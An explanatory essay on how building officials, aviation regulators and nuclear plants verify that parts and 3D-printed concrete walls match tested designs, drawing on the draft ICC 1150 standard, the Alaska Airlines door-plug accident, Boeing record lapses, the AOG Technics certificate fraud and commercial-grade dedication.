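Few officials could design a test programme for a printed wall. Structure's *3-D Printed Concrete Walls* describes how the ICC Evaluation Service (ICC-ES), which belongs to the organisation that publishes the IBC, does this for them. ICC-ES writes *acceptance criteria*, a list of the tests that a new product must pass. The manufacturer has the tests carried out, and ICC-ES publishes an evaluation report with the results and the conditions of use. The local official can rely on this report but still decides whether to approve each building.

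The criteria for printed concrete walls, AC509, date from 2019. They required the concrete to have a strength of at least 2,500 pounds per square inch and to be tested through 300 cycles of freezing and thawing. Full-size walls had to be tested under compression, bending and shear, and designers had to divide the average measured strength by three. The criteria also required bond tests at the shortest and longest times allowed between layers. At first they covered only one-storey, single-family houses.

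ICC-ES (2024) applied a later version to walls up to 40 feet (12 metres) high, printed with one machine and one mix from the company Black Buffalo. The report treats the time between layers as an essential variable. Its strength figures assume five minutes, and the engineer must deduct 20 per cent of the wall's capacity for every further five minutes, up to a total of 15 minutes. The deduction at that limit is about 40 per cent. The imaginary wall that stood for most of an hour after layer 70 would fall outside the report. Its joint would probably keep some strength, but the report provides no figure for it, and extending the rule past 15 minutes would give a capacity of zero at 30 minutes.

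The report also requires inspectors to verify the bond strength on each project. The result must be within 10 per cent of 92.5 psi, or between about 83 and 102 psi. A bond above that range also fails, which is reasonable because it suggests that the mix or the process has changed since ICC-ES evaluated it.

Houses have a separate route under an appendix to the International Residential Code, which refers officials to UL 3401, a procedure for evaluating printed buildings, according to NAHB's *Legal Considerations to Entering 3D Printed Construction* (2022). WABO, Washington State's association of building officials, summarises a version of the appendix that requires an organisation certified under UL 3401 to design the printed parts. The official reviews the design under section 104.11, and a special inspector makes an initial inspection.

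### A standard for printed walls

The American National Standards Institute approved ICC 1150, the first American consensus standard for printed walls, on 15 July 2026, according to Building Safety Journal's *Advancing the Future of Construction* (2026). In approving it, the institute confirmed that the committee followed a fair procedure, not that its engineering is right. The standard is voluntary until a government adopts it.

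The final text is not freely available, so the details below come from the third public draft, the International Code Council's *202X ICC Standard for Automated Construction Technology for 3D Printing Walls*, and some may have changed. The draft describes walls made of one or more printed shells, usually with hollow vertical cores. A crew puts steel bars in the cores and later fills the cores with grout or concrete.

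Before construction, the maker prints at least two test elements with the same mix and model of printer as the house. Each has 17 layers and no steel. The maker stops printing for at least eight hours between layers 9 and 10, as a crew might overnight, then prepares the surface by the method planned for the house before resuming. The maker also pauses for a shorter time between layers 8 and 9 and between layers 10 and 11, for the longest delay the contractor will allow without special preparation. Each element therefore contains examples of the worst joints the contractor expects to make.

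A laboratory tests these joints in two ways. In the first, it saws out at least 12 tall strips, with the eight-hour joint in the middle third, and bends them until they break. In the second, it drills down through at least three joints, including the eight-hour one, in each of at least 24 specimens and pulls on a disc fixed to the top. The laboratory records the load and the type of failure. If the specimen breaks inside a layer, the joint was stronger than the material around it. The engineer responsible for the design must judge whether the results suit the project.

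Weather can take a site outside the tested range. The draft calls for more tests if the temperature differs by more than 20°F from the trial's average. At Salida, the temperature was 58°F in the morning and had risen by 22°F when the technician stopped the arm. A trial that averaged 58°F would no longer have covered the work.

Under the draft, the maker must repeat the field tests every year, and sooner after a substantive change to the materials, the mix or the printing system. The printing system includes the software, but the draft does not specify which updates count as substantive. The draft is also less strict than NASA's rules for metal printers, because its qualification applies to a model of printer instead of an individual machine.

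The maker must keep print logs of the material batches, additive doses, weather and time of each layer, and the engineer or the official can ask to see them. This clause appears among the rules for test elements, so a contractor could argue that it does not apply to the house itself. An official who wants a log of the house would be wise to make one a condition of the permit.

### What the inspector checks during printing

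When printing starts, a special inspector compares the mix, printer, nozzle, weather, steel, and printed bead size with those in the qualification. The inspector must then return at least once a day during printing. On each visit, the inspector measures the bead and the wall, notes any tears or gaps, and tests fresh concrete from the nozzle.

If a layer takes ten minutes, a printer can lay 72 in a 12-hour day. An inspector who stays for an hour sees about six of them. A daily visit can catch a bad mix or a leaning wall, but it will probably miss a single long pause in printing.

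Strength tests may also miss a weak bond between layers. Each week, a laboratory crushes at least five cubes sawn from the walls or a mock-up, each with a joint. But crushing presses the layers together, so it hardly tests the bond. The official may also waive this test for small houses that meet certain limits. The draft requires no further test of the bond until the next qualification, whereas the Black Buffalo report requires one on every project.

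The draft has stricter rules for steel in the cores than for steel between the layers. An inspector must check all the vertical bars before concrete covers them. This is a natural hold point, since the cores stay empty until someone fills them. Horizontal steel and the ties that connect the shells need checking only if the crew is placing them during a visit, so an inspector could follow this rule exactly and never see most of the horizontal steel.

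The International Code Council's *2025 ICC 1150 Permissive to mandatory verbiage revisions* (2025) left that gap in place. The revisions may even have weakened the rule for vertical bars. They require an inspection "where" someone has verified the bars before they are covered, which, read literally, makes that verification a condition for the inspection instead of a duty. The committee probably did not intend that, and the final standard may differ.

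### Which checks need a person on site

A clock in the printer can time every layer, which no visiting inspector can do, and a scanner can measure the wall all night. Other checks, however, involve wet concrete or a surface that someone has to prepare. The draft lets an official accept equivalent alternatives to its requirements, and remote inspection could be one of them. The table suggests which checks could reasonably be done that way.

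| Check | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|
| Time between layers, temperature and humidity | Automatic logging, with a locked stop if a value leaves its limits |
| Bead size, wall thickness and lean | A laser scanner, with occasional measurements by hand |
| Printer model, nozzle and type of steel | A remote inspector on live video, with delivery records |
| Flow, air content and strength samples | A person at the nozzle, then a laboratory |
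| Surface preparation after a long stop | A worker to do it, and an inspector or camera to confirm it |
| Horizontal steel and ties | A camera that records each piece before the next layer |
| Vertical steel | An inspector on site, or a remote one if a camera can reach down every core |

Fresh concrete is the hardest to test remotely, because the draft gives the tester five minutes from taking a sample to finish the tests and mould the specimens. For the other checks, the main difficulty is keeping the inspector independent of the contractor. The contractor owns the printer and probably the cameras, so a remote inspector should be able to choose what to look at and receive the images directly, rather than review only pictures the contractor selected.

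An automatic check can also be better than a visit because it can stop the work in time. If the printer locks 15 minutes after the last layer, someone has to prepare the surface before printing resumes.

### Two permitted houses in California

In July, Quirke (2026) reported on Sacramento's first permitted printed home in *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent*. The contractor K4K Construction used RIC Robotics' machine to print the walls of the 1,200-square-foot (111-square-metre) second home in 12 days. The roof, services, interior finishes and inspections were still to come. RIC Robotics said the project had established the city's first route to a permit for a printed home, but its announcement does not describe the tests or the inspection schedule.

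Los Angeles County issued its first permit for a printed house in late February 2026, according to the contractor, PCI Builders (2026). The house is in the area that the Eaton Fire burned in January 2025. *Los Angeles County approves first printed home* (Quirke, 2026) reports that by late September the printing was complete and the builders were working on the plumbing, electrical system and roof. PCI Builders and RIC Robotics had created a "permitting and inspection technique" that other teams could use. Neither company appears to have published it, so officials elsewhere could not yet copy or assess it.

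Both permits were issued before ICC 1150 received final approval. The standard would not have been enough anyway, because it allows designers to rely on printed walls for earthquake resistance only in seismic design categories A and B, the two mildest, and most of California is in higher ones. The Black Buffalo report has the same limit. The Sacramento Valley Association of Building Officials' *2025 California Residential Code Significant Changes* lists an appendix on printed buildings, which may have helped. Or the engineers may have treated the printed shells as a mould and relied on ordinary reinforced concrete inside them. The companies did not explain in their announcements which approach the engineers took.

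PCI Builders also advertises walls "without cold joints". A cold joint forms when fresh concrete meets concrete that has already begun to harden. The company gives one to two weeks for printing the walls of a 1,500-square-foot home, while Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Could Sonic Fire Tech replace traditional water sprinklers in California homes?* (2026) gives about 12 hours. Both figures could be right if the shorter one counts only the time when the nozzle is running. But a crew that stops printing overnight leaves a cold joint. The crew could print each section of wall to full height in one session, but that would only move the joints to the ends of the sections. An inspector should ask for the layer times before accepting the claim.

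### A student residence stalled in Windsor

The University of Windsor planned a three-storey student residence with 3D-printed walls. Its partner Aretek designed and tested the wall system using existing masonry standards. BetaKit's *Aretek is printing a new path for the construction industry*, a sponsored article, reports that the system received Ontario's first permit of its kind for an "alternative solution". York University's *York research brings 3D-printed concrete closer to real-world use* credits York's laboratories with helping secure regulatory approval.

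The project has nevertheless stopped indefinitely, Maluske reports in *Not up to code*. Some printed concrete was in place in December 2025, but it has since been removed, along with the tower that supported the printing equipment. The foundation remains. The university says that the materials have passed tests and exceed current safety standards, but that the building code does not yet formally include them for this type of structure. The city has offered ways to make the project comply, and the construction permit is still valid.

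The university describes the project as being at the "municipal occupancy approval stage", which is puzzling because the site has no walls. Nobody has publicly explained why the concrete came down, so the case is not evidence that the walls were weak. The Government of Ontario's *Building materials evaluation commission decisions*, updated in October 2026, lists no printed concrete wall among the province's recent authorisations. This does not contradict Aretek's account, because a city can approve an alternative for one building without provincial authorisation.

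Tests can show that a material is strong when mixed and printed properly. An official must also decide which requirements a printed wall has to meet and whether the wall on site matches the samples. Windsor and the two Californian projects had building permits, but these did not determine whether anyone could live there. The Californian houses still needed final approval when the reports appeared.

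### Finished work that nobody inspected

Owners sometimes ask for approval after the work is covered. According to Structure, this is extremely difficult for the owner and the engineer if required special inspections never took place. At the end of a project, the engineer normally writes a letter stating that the building generally conforms to the drawings. The engineer bases the letter on site visits and special inspection reports, and has little basis for it without them.

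Under the exposure rule, the official can simply make the owner open up the work. This is cheap for wiring behind wallboard but expensive for steel in concrete. To limit the damage, the official can accept a few openings, and should choose some for their importance and others at random, as CityCenter could have done at the Harmon.

An official may also accept a report from an independent engineer. Its value depends on what the engineer examined. A report that combines scans for steel, drilled samples and new calculations provides new product evidence, but a letter based on a walk through the finished rooms adds almost nothing, even with a professional stamp. If the calculations leave too much doubt, the engineer can add a load test.

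The official can also refuse without proving that the building is dangerous, because the owner has to show that it complies. The owner might still avoid demolition, for example by adding a steel frame so that the uninspected walls no longer hold up the roof.

### A house printed overnight

Suppose a crew goes home at six in the evening and leaves a printer working on the imaginary wall, this time with hollow cores. At ten minutes a layer, the printer adds 72 layers by six in the morning with nobody present. This would not necessarily violate the draft of ICC 1150, because an inspector who came that afternoon and returns in the morning has visited once on each day.

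The morning inspection should begin before anyone fills the cores. At that point the vertical steel is either still visible or not yet installed, so none of it was covered overnight. The horizontal steel is more worrying because, if nobody was there to place it, either a machine placed it or it is missing. The inspector needs images of each piece or a scan of the wall to find the metal.

If an independent system recorded when the printer placed each layer, the inspector can compare every gap between layers with the tested limit. If one gap lasted 50 minutes and the limit was 15, the contractor can cut the wall down to that joint, prepare the surface by the tested method, and print the upper part again.

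If the log is missing, all the overnight joints are in doubt, and an engineer looking for a single bad one would have to cut into nearly all of them. Knocking down the night's work and repeating it with a working log would be more sensible. A printer that can build most of a wall in one night can also replace it cheaply, as long as nobody has filled the cores or put a roof on it.

The decision is harder if the owner doesn't call the official until the house is finished. The cores are the best place to start, because the draft relies on them to carry sideways forces to the foundation and the roof. An engineer could scan every core for steel and open some to check the bars and the filling. If both are sound, a poor joint between layers matters less, since the bars cross it and the shells span sideways from core to core. The joint could still slide if an earthquake pushed the wall along its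 length, so the engineer would need to calculate whether the bars alone could prevent that. If they could not, the official should keep the house empty until the owner strengthens it.

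## Production records, and aircraft parts that lack them

A building official usually judges one building at a time, but an aviation authority oversees thousands of aircraft built to the same drawings. It therefore approves the design once, approves the factory separately, and relies on documents to connect each part to both approvals. A part without those documents normally can't be used, even if it looks perfect.

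### How a part gets its papers

Under the American rules, eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (Part 21), a *type certificate* approves a design, including the drawings, the materials, and any manufacturing processes on which the product's strength depends.

During approval, engineers test prototypes, but a test is evidence about the design only if the prototype matches the drawings. A *conformity inspection* checks whether it does. If a bracket survives its load test but is three millimetres thick where the drawing specifies two, the test doesn't show that the two-millimetre bracket the factory will make would also survive.

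A *production certificate* approves the maker's quality system. *Sec. 21.137 Quality system* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires this system to ensure that each article "conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation". The FAA may inspect the factory and its products and witness any tests, but the maker's staff do most of the checking.

Each finished aircraft also needs an airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let the manufacturer issue. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA restored Boeing's authority to issue these certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to Walsh's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (2026).

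Spare aircraft parts come with a release certificate. Mr Justice Picken (2026) describes the British system in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, in which he sentenced a dealer for forging these certificates. An approved inspector checks a new part before shipment and signs a certificate that it conforms to the design data. The certificate carries a tracking number, and the issuer must keep a copy so that others can verify it later. This gives the part *traceability*, meaning that someone can link it to its material, its production steps, and the people or machines that carried them out.

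### Two identical bolts

A mechanic may fit a steel bolt to an aircraft if it has a release certificate, but may not fit one that has no papers, even if the two have the same dimensions, weight, hardness and markings.

A bolt's certificate is evidence about properties that the mechanic has not measured or cannot measure. Bad heat treatment can leave a bolt brittle, for example, and earlier use can leave it with a tiny fatigue crack. If a bolt without a certificate really is identical to a certified one, it will break at the same load, and scrapping it is a waste. But the mechanic knows only that the two bolts match in the properties that someone has measured.

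Bolts without papers, like lost production logs, are not a random selection. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 bolts and scraps 1,000 because of bad heat treatment, and a clerk loses the papers for another 1,000 that are sound. If a thief takes 500 of the scrapped bolts, and one dealer ends up with those and the 1,000 sound bolts without papers, a third of the dealer's bolts are bad, compared with 1 per cent of the factory's output.

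Production records are useful even when they are wrong, because they make recalls possible. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2026) orders checks on cargo barrier fittings in some 787s, after suppliers reported that they might have used the wrong titanium alloy. Technicians can identify the alloy with eddy currents or a handheld X-ray instrument. The original records evidently did not keep the suspect fittings out, but they can help narrow down which aircraft need checking. If a steel mill discovers a contaminated batch two years after selling it, an airline can look up whether a bolt with records came from that batch, but it would have to test or replace a bolt without them.

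Refusing bolts without papers also discourages theft and counterfeiting, because stolen and fake parts become harder to sell. But it rewards forging the papers, since Picken notes that engine parts are worth less without the manufacturer's certificate, and a dealer who can fake that certificate makes an easy profit.

The bolts also differ legally. When the approved design specifies a process, a bolt conforms only if its maker followed it, so one of two bolts in the same physical state may conform while the other does not. This is why Aviation Week's *AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (2026) can say that falsified records "rendered" parts unairworthy. The forgery removed the basis for accepting the parts, even though it did not weaken the metal.

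The case for refusing the second bolt is therefore strong if it holds an engine together and must resist fatigue. The case is much weaker for a plastic trim clip, because an inspector can check all of its relevant properties in a minute. Still, a blanket rule is easier to enforce than a mechanic's judgement about which parts matter, and replacing one bolt is usually cheap.

### The door plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

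On 5 January 2024, a panel came off the side of a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A flight attendant and seven passengers suffered minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, about 74 centimetres wide and 150 high, which fills an opening that some versions of the aircraft use as an emergency exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards. All four were missing before Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

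The trouble began with five damaged rivets beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had staff at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, to fix such problems. On 6 September 2023, a mechanic and an inspector working for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing discovered that the record was false when one of its own inspectors looked at the rivets and found that they were "just painted over". The mechanic later explained that he had confused the aircraft with another he was working on that day.

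To replace the rivets, Boeing had to open the plug, which meant taking out the bolts. Its procedures required a *removal record*, which cancels the earlier approval of the installation, lists the steps for restoring it, and calls for a quality inspector to approve the result. On 17 September, someone noted in the problem-tracking system that any removal had to be written up first. Another entry the next morning reported that a mechanic was opening the plug, but nobody created the removal record.

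The plug was still open shortly after five in the afternoon on 19 September. About an hour and a half later, a text message between employees about restoring the cabin interior included a photograph of the plug closed. Three of the four bolt positions are visible in the photograph, and all three are empty.

Anyone who knew where the bolts belonged could easily have seen the defect, but nothing prompted a qualified person to check. The factory's production system still contained the earlier approval and had no record of anyone disturbing the plug since. On 20 September, a quality inspector gave final approval for the rivet job. She checked that others had signed for each step but did not look at the aircraft, where interior panels already covered the plug.

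Boeing's tracking system had an entry about opening the door, but its production system had no removal record. A routine comparison of the two could have revealed the conflict before the aircraft left the factory.

### What the investigators could not reconstruct

The NTSB never established who opened the plug or who closed it. Badge records showed that the door team's manager, a team leader and three other members had logged in at the fuselage on the morning the plug was opened, but not what they did there. None of the workers who gave statements said they knew who had done the job. The one team member experienced with plugs was on leave, and no door worker was on duty when the plug was closed.

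Boeing kept production records for the life of an aircraft plus ten years, but security video for only 30 days. The accident happened about three and a half months after the work, so the video, which was the most useful recording, was gone.

Removal records showed that workers had opened or removed plugs on six aircraft at Renton between 2022 and September 2023. But those records leave out every undocumented opening, so they can't show whether failures to document the work were rare.

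The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give workers enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the removal process consistently. The instructions were more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than reasons to create a record. Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. The FAA's ineffective oversight also contributed, because the agency did not make Boeing fix the recurring problem. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the US Transportation Department's inspector general has since begun an audit of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers.

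The NTSB recommended that Boeing make the removal instructions clear and concise, retrain workers regularly on when they need a record, and document who has received which training. It recommended that the FAA improve its own record systems so that inspectors can spot repeated violations, and keep audit records for more than five years.

Boeing had already changed its production system so that only workers with extra training can start a removal record. This should prevent badly written records, but it could make missing records more likely if a worker without that training opens a plug when no qualified colleague is around.

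Changing the plug itself may be more reliable, because an unsecured plug would then be noticeable even if workers forgot to make a record. Boeing and Spirit designed two more devices that hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers cannot install the wall panels unless these devices are engaged. Any removed bolts would also hang from cords in plain sight. In May 2025, Boeing was still working on certification and expected to start fitting the design to new aircraft in 2026.

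### Tests that existed only on paper

Nobody had claimed to inspect the closed door plug. In 2024, Boeing discovered a different problem on the 787, where workers had recorded tests they had not done. The tests covered the places where the wings join the fuselage and, according to the broadcaster DW, were meant to confirm that electricity could flow safely between the components.

A Boeing employee noticed something irregular and told a manager, who passed it on. The company then found that several people had skipped a required test and recorded it as complete, according to an internal memo quoted by Fortune (2024). A check of the paperwork alone would probably have missed this, because the records showed that the test had been done.

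Boeing reported the matter to the FAA, which opened an investigation. The company reinspected the 787s still in production, and the FAA required a plan for those already flying, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA investigating whether Boeing falsified 787 inspection reports*. Boeing's engineers judged there was no immediate danger, and no aircraft left service at the time. The FAA does not appear to have announced how its investigation ended.

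The company had faced similar problems before. *Falsified papers, sloppy work led FAA to fine Boeing in 2015* (Gates, 2017) describes a pattern of falsified paperwork and ignored procedures at Boeing and its suppliers that led to a $12 million settlement.

In February 2026, the FAA proposed checks on sealant in the centre fuel tanks of some 787s already in service, because the sealant had not received the required inspections during production. According to the Federal Register (2026), a defect in the sealant could lead to an explosion if lightning struck the aircraft. The proposal does not connect this lapse with the false records of 2024, although both involve the area where the wings meet the fuselage.

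Ryan (2026), in *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*, reports that the final order takes effect on 7 December. He describes the problem as a lack of documents confirming the inspections, while the proposal described the inspections as not done. Either way, technicians must examine the sealant, test whether it sticks, and repair it if necessary. The FAA estimates 34 hours of work and $2,890 for each of 60 American aircraft, before any repairs. The order is fairly cheap because technicians can still inspect the sealant on a finished aircraft.

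### Sixty thousand engine parts with forged certificates

AOG Technics was a small British dealer in aircraft parts that Jose Zamora ran from his home. Between January 2019 and July 2023, it sold, for about £6.9 million, 60,234 parts with forged release certificates. Most were for the CFM56, an engine that powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. The parts included bolts, seals, washers and turbine blades.

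Zamora began by altering genuine certificates that an employee of the airline TAP Air Portugal had sent him. From April 2020, he made his own with the help of a graphic designer. He also forged papers that appeared to show AOG buying directly from the engine maker Safran, and he signed emails as staff who seem not to have existed. Picken called the forged certificates "almost indistinguishable" from real ones.

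The discovery was partly luck. In 2023, TAP's maintenance division was discussing the correct version of a turbine part with CFM International, the joint venture that makes the engine, and mentioned that it had also received some of these parts from AOG with a Safran certificate. Safran checked the document and replied that the person who had supposedly signed it did not work there. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes this as an airline checking whether a part was authentic. Picken's fuller account suggests that TAP might not have asked without the technical question.

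AOG's fictitious quality director then asked TAP to send the parts back for inspection. TAP kept them in quarantine, which preserved the evidence. By mid-July, TAP had traced AOG parts to 52 engines it maintained and to two British-registered aircraft. The operators grounded the affected aircraft until mechanics had replaced the parts.

In August, the British and European authorities told the industry to search its records for parts that came from AOG, directly or through another dealer. The European notice advised owners to ask the organisation named on each certificate whether it had issued the document. If it had not, owners should quarantine loose parts and replace any already fitted. American Airlines had bought nothing directly from AOG but found AOG parts in 28 of its engines, at a cost of about $29.2 million. More than half of that was spent on leasing replacement engines.

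Zamora said he had believed the parts were airworthy and knew of no safety problems with them. Picken replied that without genuine documents, nobody could know whether the parts qualified for a certificate or were even new. AOG had sold the parts for about £4.4 million. Known losses came to £39.3 million, though some of them may overlap. Zamora was sentenced to four years and eight months in prison.

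These parts were much more expensive to deal with than the sealant on the 787s. A technician can do a missed adhesion test later, but nobody can find out where a bolt came from by repeating its manufacture. Testing each bolt would also make little sense when a new one with genuine paperwork costs less than the tests.

### When the machine writes the log

If a robot had replaced the rivets and closed the door plug, it could have recorded every movement automatically, so nobody would have had to remember to create a removal record. Software could then have compared the number of bolts removed with the number refitted and stopped the aircraft from moving on if they differed.

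But like a printer's record of its nozzle position, the log covers only what the machine measures. An entry that it tightened the third bolt to 40 newton-metres may mean only that its motor met that much resistance. If the tool jammed against the frame, the motor could meet the same resistance with no bolt there, and the log would be false even though nobody had altered it.

Engineers can use cryptography to make a log nearly tamper-proof, meaning that nobody can change it without others noticing. But the log's accuracy also depends on the sensors and on how the software interprets their readings.

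A machine can digitally sign a log entry by using a secret key to calculate a code from the entry's text. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, removing an entry from the middle leaves a hash that doesn't match the entry before it. Such signatures would have made forgery much harder for Zamora, because without Safran's secret key, no certificate he altered or created would have passed the check.

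Digital signatures would not have helped with the rivets, since the mechanic would have signed his mistaken entry with a valid key. A signature also cannot connect a certificate to a particular bag of washers. A dealer could send a copy of an unaltered certificate with different washers, and the buyer could detect the swap only by checking a serial number or noticing that someone had already used the certificate. A maker that controls its machine's key can also rewrite the whole log and sign it again. Signatures on all the existing entries do not reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as the opening of the plug.

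**Independent sensors.** A camera above the plug could show whether the holes were empty. A scale under the robot's tray could show whether four bolts had left it. The scale is cheap and would work even if the tool jammed, but it couldn't distinguish an installed bolt from one that fell on the floor.

Suppose that when a bolt is missing, the robot wrongly logs it as fitted once in 1,000 times, and the camera overlooks the gap once in 50. If their errors are unrelated, both fail only once in 50,000 times. But if half the robot's errors happen when the plug sits at an awkward angle that also blocks the camera's view, both fail about once in 2,000 times, and adding the camera only halves the risk. As with repeated inspections, the second check should therefore work on a different physical principle, and it should not share the first one's power supply, software or blind spots. Someone other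 than the maker should calibrate it.

If an insurer, regulator or other independent body receives the log as the work happens, the maker can't secretly rewrite it after an accident. The outside body can also decide how long to keep the files, and if data stops arriving, it can notice and ask why while the part is still accessible. A copy of Boeing's video kept for a year might have shown the NTSB who closed the door plug and whether that person had the bolts.

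Makers may object that detailed logs contain trade secrets. They can keep each file themselves and deposit only a timestamped hash of it. Checking the file against the hash would later reveal any change, but the hash would be little use if the maker had lost the file or refused to produce it.

A record kept in secure custody can still be false, as the inspection reports on the Harmon Hotel's steel were. An outside body therefore needs to check the log against other evidence, such as the camera's images or the number of bolts left in the tray, before the next step hides the work. For the door plug, a clear photograph of all four bolts, sent to an inspector before anyone fitted the wall panels, would have been more useful than years of securely stored motor readings.

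## Accepting a part made outside an approved quality system

An airline normally rejects a part without papers, but an American nuclear plant may use a safety part from a factory that nobody supervised under nuclear rules. Someone must first identify the properties the part needs to do its job and then verify each one. This procedure is called commercial-grade dedication.

Until the late 1970s, nuclear plants could buy safety parts only from makers with a nuclear quality programme, according to EPRI's *Guideline for the Acceptance of Commercial-Grade Items in Nuclear Safety-Related Applications* (2014), a manual from the electricity industry's research institute. Then companies built fewer new plants, and many makers gave up those programmes. Existing plants still needed spare parts and could buy some of them only as ordinary commercial products, so they needed a way to accept parts made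 outside an approved quality system.

### What the law allows

The rules for accepting such a part, a process called dedication, are in Part 21 of the US nuclear regulations, which is separate from the aviation rules of the same number. eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions* defines a safety part as one that helps to contain the reactor's coolant, shut the reactor down, or limit the release of radiation in an accident. Dedication must provide "reasonable assurance" that the part will perform its safety function. The plant, a specialist firm or even the part's manufacturer can dedicate a part, but whoever does so must follow the nuclear quality rules (Appendix B), keep records and report defects. The nuclear quality system then applies to checking the part instead of making it.

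Dedication starts from an approved design, so if the drawing makes a bracket too thin, dedication can only confirm that the bracket matches the drawing. EPRI also warns that dedication cannot certify that an item meets an industrial code, because that requires proof that the item meets every requirement in the code, including those that do not affect its safety function. A buyer may therefore be able to show that a piece of steel is strong enough for its job but not that it belongs to a particular standard grade.

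The NRC endorsed EPRI's method, with some exceptions, in *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Items for Use in Nuclear Power Plants* (2017), and issued a revised guide in 2024. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a voluntary alternative to the quality rules in Appendix B, with stricter demands on parts that matter more to safety. The NRC would also stop overseeing suppliers "when appropriate", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commissioners were due to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

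### From the part's job to a list of measurements

An engineer first states the safety function the part will perform at its specific location in the plant. The engineer then identifies how the part could fail to perform that function and which properties would prevent each failure. These properties are the part's *critical characteristics*. For each one, the engineer sets an acceptable range and chooses a way to verify it.

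EPRI gives the example of an electrical connector, which must pass signals with little resistance and carry its rated current without overheating. Vibration could fracture it and break the circuit. Its insulation could fail and cause a short circuit, which might send a false signal or cut the power to other devices. It could also overheat and make instruments give wrong readings. An engineer can derive the measurements from this list: contact resistance, insulation resistance, temperature rise at rated current, and whether the connector survives vibration.

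The list of critical characteristics is usually shorter than the list of design requirements. In *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs*, the NRC says it has never required buyers to treat every design requirement as a critical characteristic. For a valve stem, the rod that moves a valve's closing part, EPRI includes chemical composition, tensile strength and surface finish among the design requirements, but lists only shape, length, diameter, hardness, and material and grade as critical characteristics.

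EPRI reasons that verifying well-chosen properties also gives assurance about the others. This reasoning is sensible for a stem cut from ordinary steel bar, because steel of a known grade and hardness usually has a predictable tensile strength. It is riskier when the process that made the stem is unknown. A 3D-printed stem could have the right composition and hardness at its surface but contain a layer that never fused. It would then snap under a load that an ordinary stem would carry.

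A buyer who does not know where the part will be installed can ask the plant, or treat everything the part does as a safety function. Under EPRI's rule, the part cannot be dedicated unless the buyer can verify every critical characteristic.

### Four ways to verify a characteristic

The first method, testing and inspecting the part after delivery, works for any property that someone can measure on the finished part, whoever made it. EPRI wants inspectors to record the actual value. If a dimension may be anything from 2.5 to 2.7 inches and the part measures 2.6, the inspector should write "2.6" instead of "pass". In *Inspection of Commercial-Grade Dedication Programs*, a procedure for its own inspectors, the NRC adds that a matching part number and a certificate are not enough. Buyers may test a sample if they have evidence that the items form a uniform lot. Without it, they may have to test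 every item, according to the 2017 edition of the same procedure.

A buyer can also survey the supplier by sending someone to the factory to read the procedures that control particular critical characteristics and watch workers apply them to the same or similar items. A survey can show, for example, that a factory reliably keeps two grades of steel apart. A general audit of the factory's quality system does not count. The NRC does not accept a survey as the only evidence if the supplier has no written controls or does not follow them. If the controls are good, the buyer makes them a condition of the order, so a survey works best before production starts.

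In source verification, the buyer's inspector watches the work or the tests at the factory before the part leaves. The inspector can set hold points during production, so this is the natural method for properties that later work will hide. The NRC also allows inspectors to watch remotely in circumstances such as a pandemic, under certain conditions.

The last method relies on the past performance of the item or its supplier, such as years of trouble-free service or good results in earlier tests. EPRI allows a buyer to use this method alone only if the record covers the whole industry and applies directly to the critical characteristics and the intended safety use. A survey, normally within the last three years, must also have confirmed that the maker controls changes to the design, process and materials. The survey matters because the maker may have changed the product since earning the record.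 For example, twenty years of good service from a relay is poor evidence about one made last month from a new plastic. In practice, buyers mostly use a good record to justify testing fewer items.

### A bracket from an unattended robotic cell

Suppose a robotic cell in an ordinary factory makes 40 steel brackets in one night. The robots cut the plates, weld each pair into an L, drill four holes and apply a protective coating. Nobody is there, and no log survives. A nuclear plant wants the brackets to support a pipe that carries emergency cooling water. Its engineers have approved the design, but the plant still has to find out whether these 40 brackets match it in every way that affects safety.

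The bracket's safety function is to hold the pipe in place in normal use and during an earthquake. The table lists the main ways the bracket could fail and what the buyer could still check.

| How the bracket could fail | Critical characteristics | What the buyer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| It does not fit, or a bolt tears out | Size and position of the holes | Measure every bracket |
| It bends too far | Thickness and yield strength | Measure every thickness, and pull apart samples of the steel |
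| The weld breaks | Size and fusion of the weld, absence of cracks | Inspect every weld with ultrasound, and load every bracket |
| It snaps in an earthquake | Toughness of the plate and the weld | Cut up some brackets and strike notched specimens |
| It rusts through | Thickness and adhesion of the coating | Gauge every coating, and test adhesion on samples |

The buyer relies mainly on tests after delivery. If the bracket has to withstand 10 kilonewtons in an earthquake, the buyer can load each one to 15. Any crack in a surviving bracket would then have to grow to 2.25 times its length before 10 kilonewtons could break it, by the square rule for proof tests. But steel can be more brittle under a sudden jolt than under a slow pull, so this load test does not replace the test for toughness.

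A survey of the factory can still help a little. It may show that the steel store held only one grade of plate that week, or that the robots' welding program has not changed since a successful trial. But it cannot show that the welding current stayed within its limits that night. If the factory lost a log it was supposed to keep, the surveyor has also found a control that the factory did not carry out.

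Nobody can witness the welding now, but an inspector could still go to the factory to witness the load tests. This would be useful if no other site has a suitable test rig. Even if the cell made ten thousand good brackets on earlier nights, the inspector cannot tell from them how it worked on the night it made this bracket.

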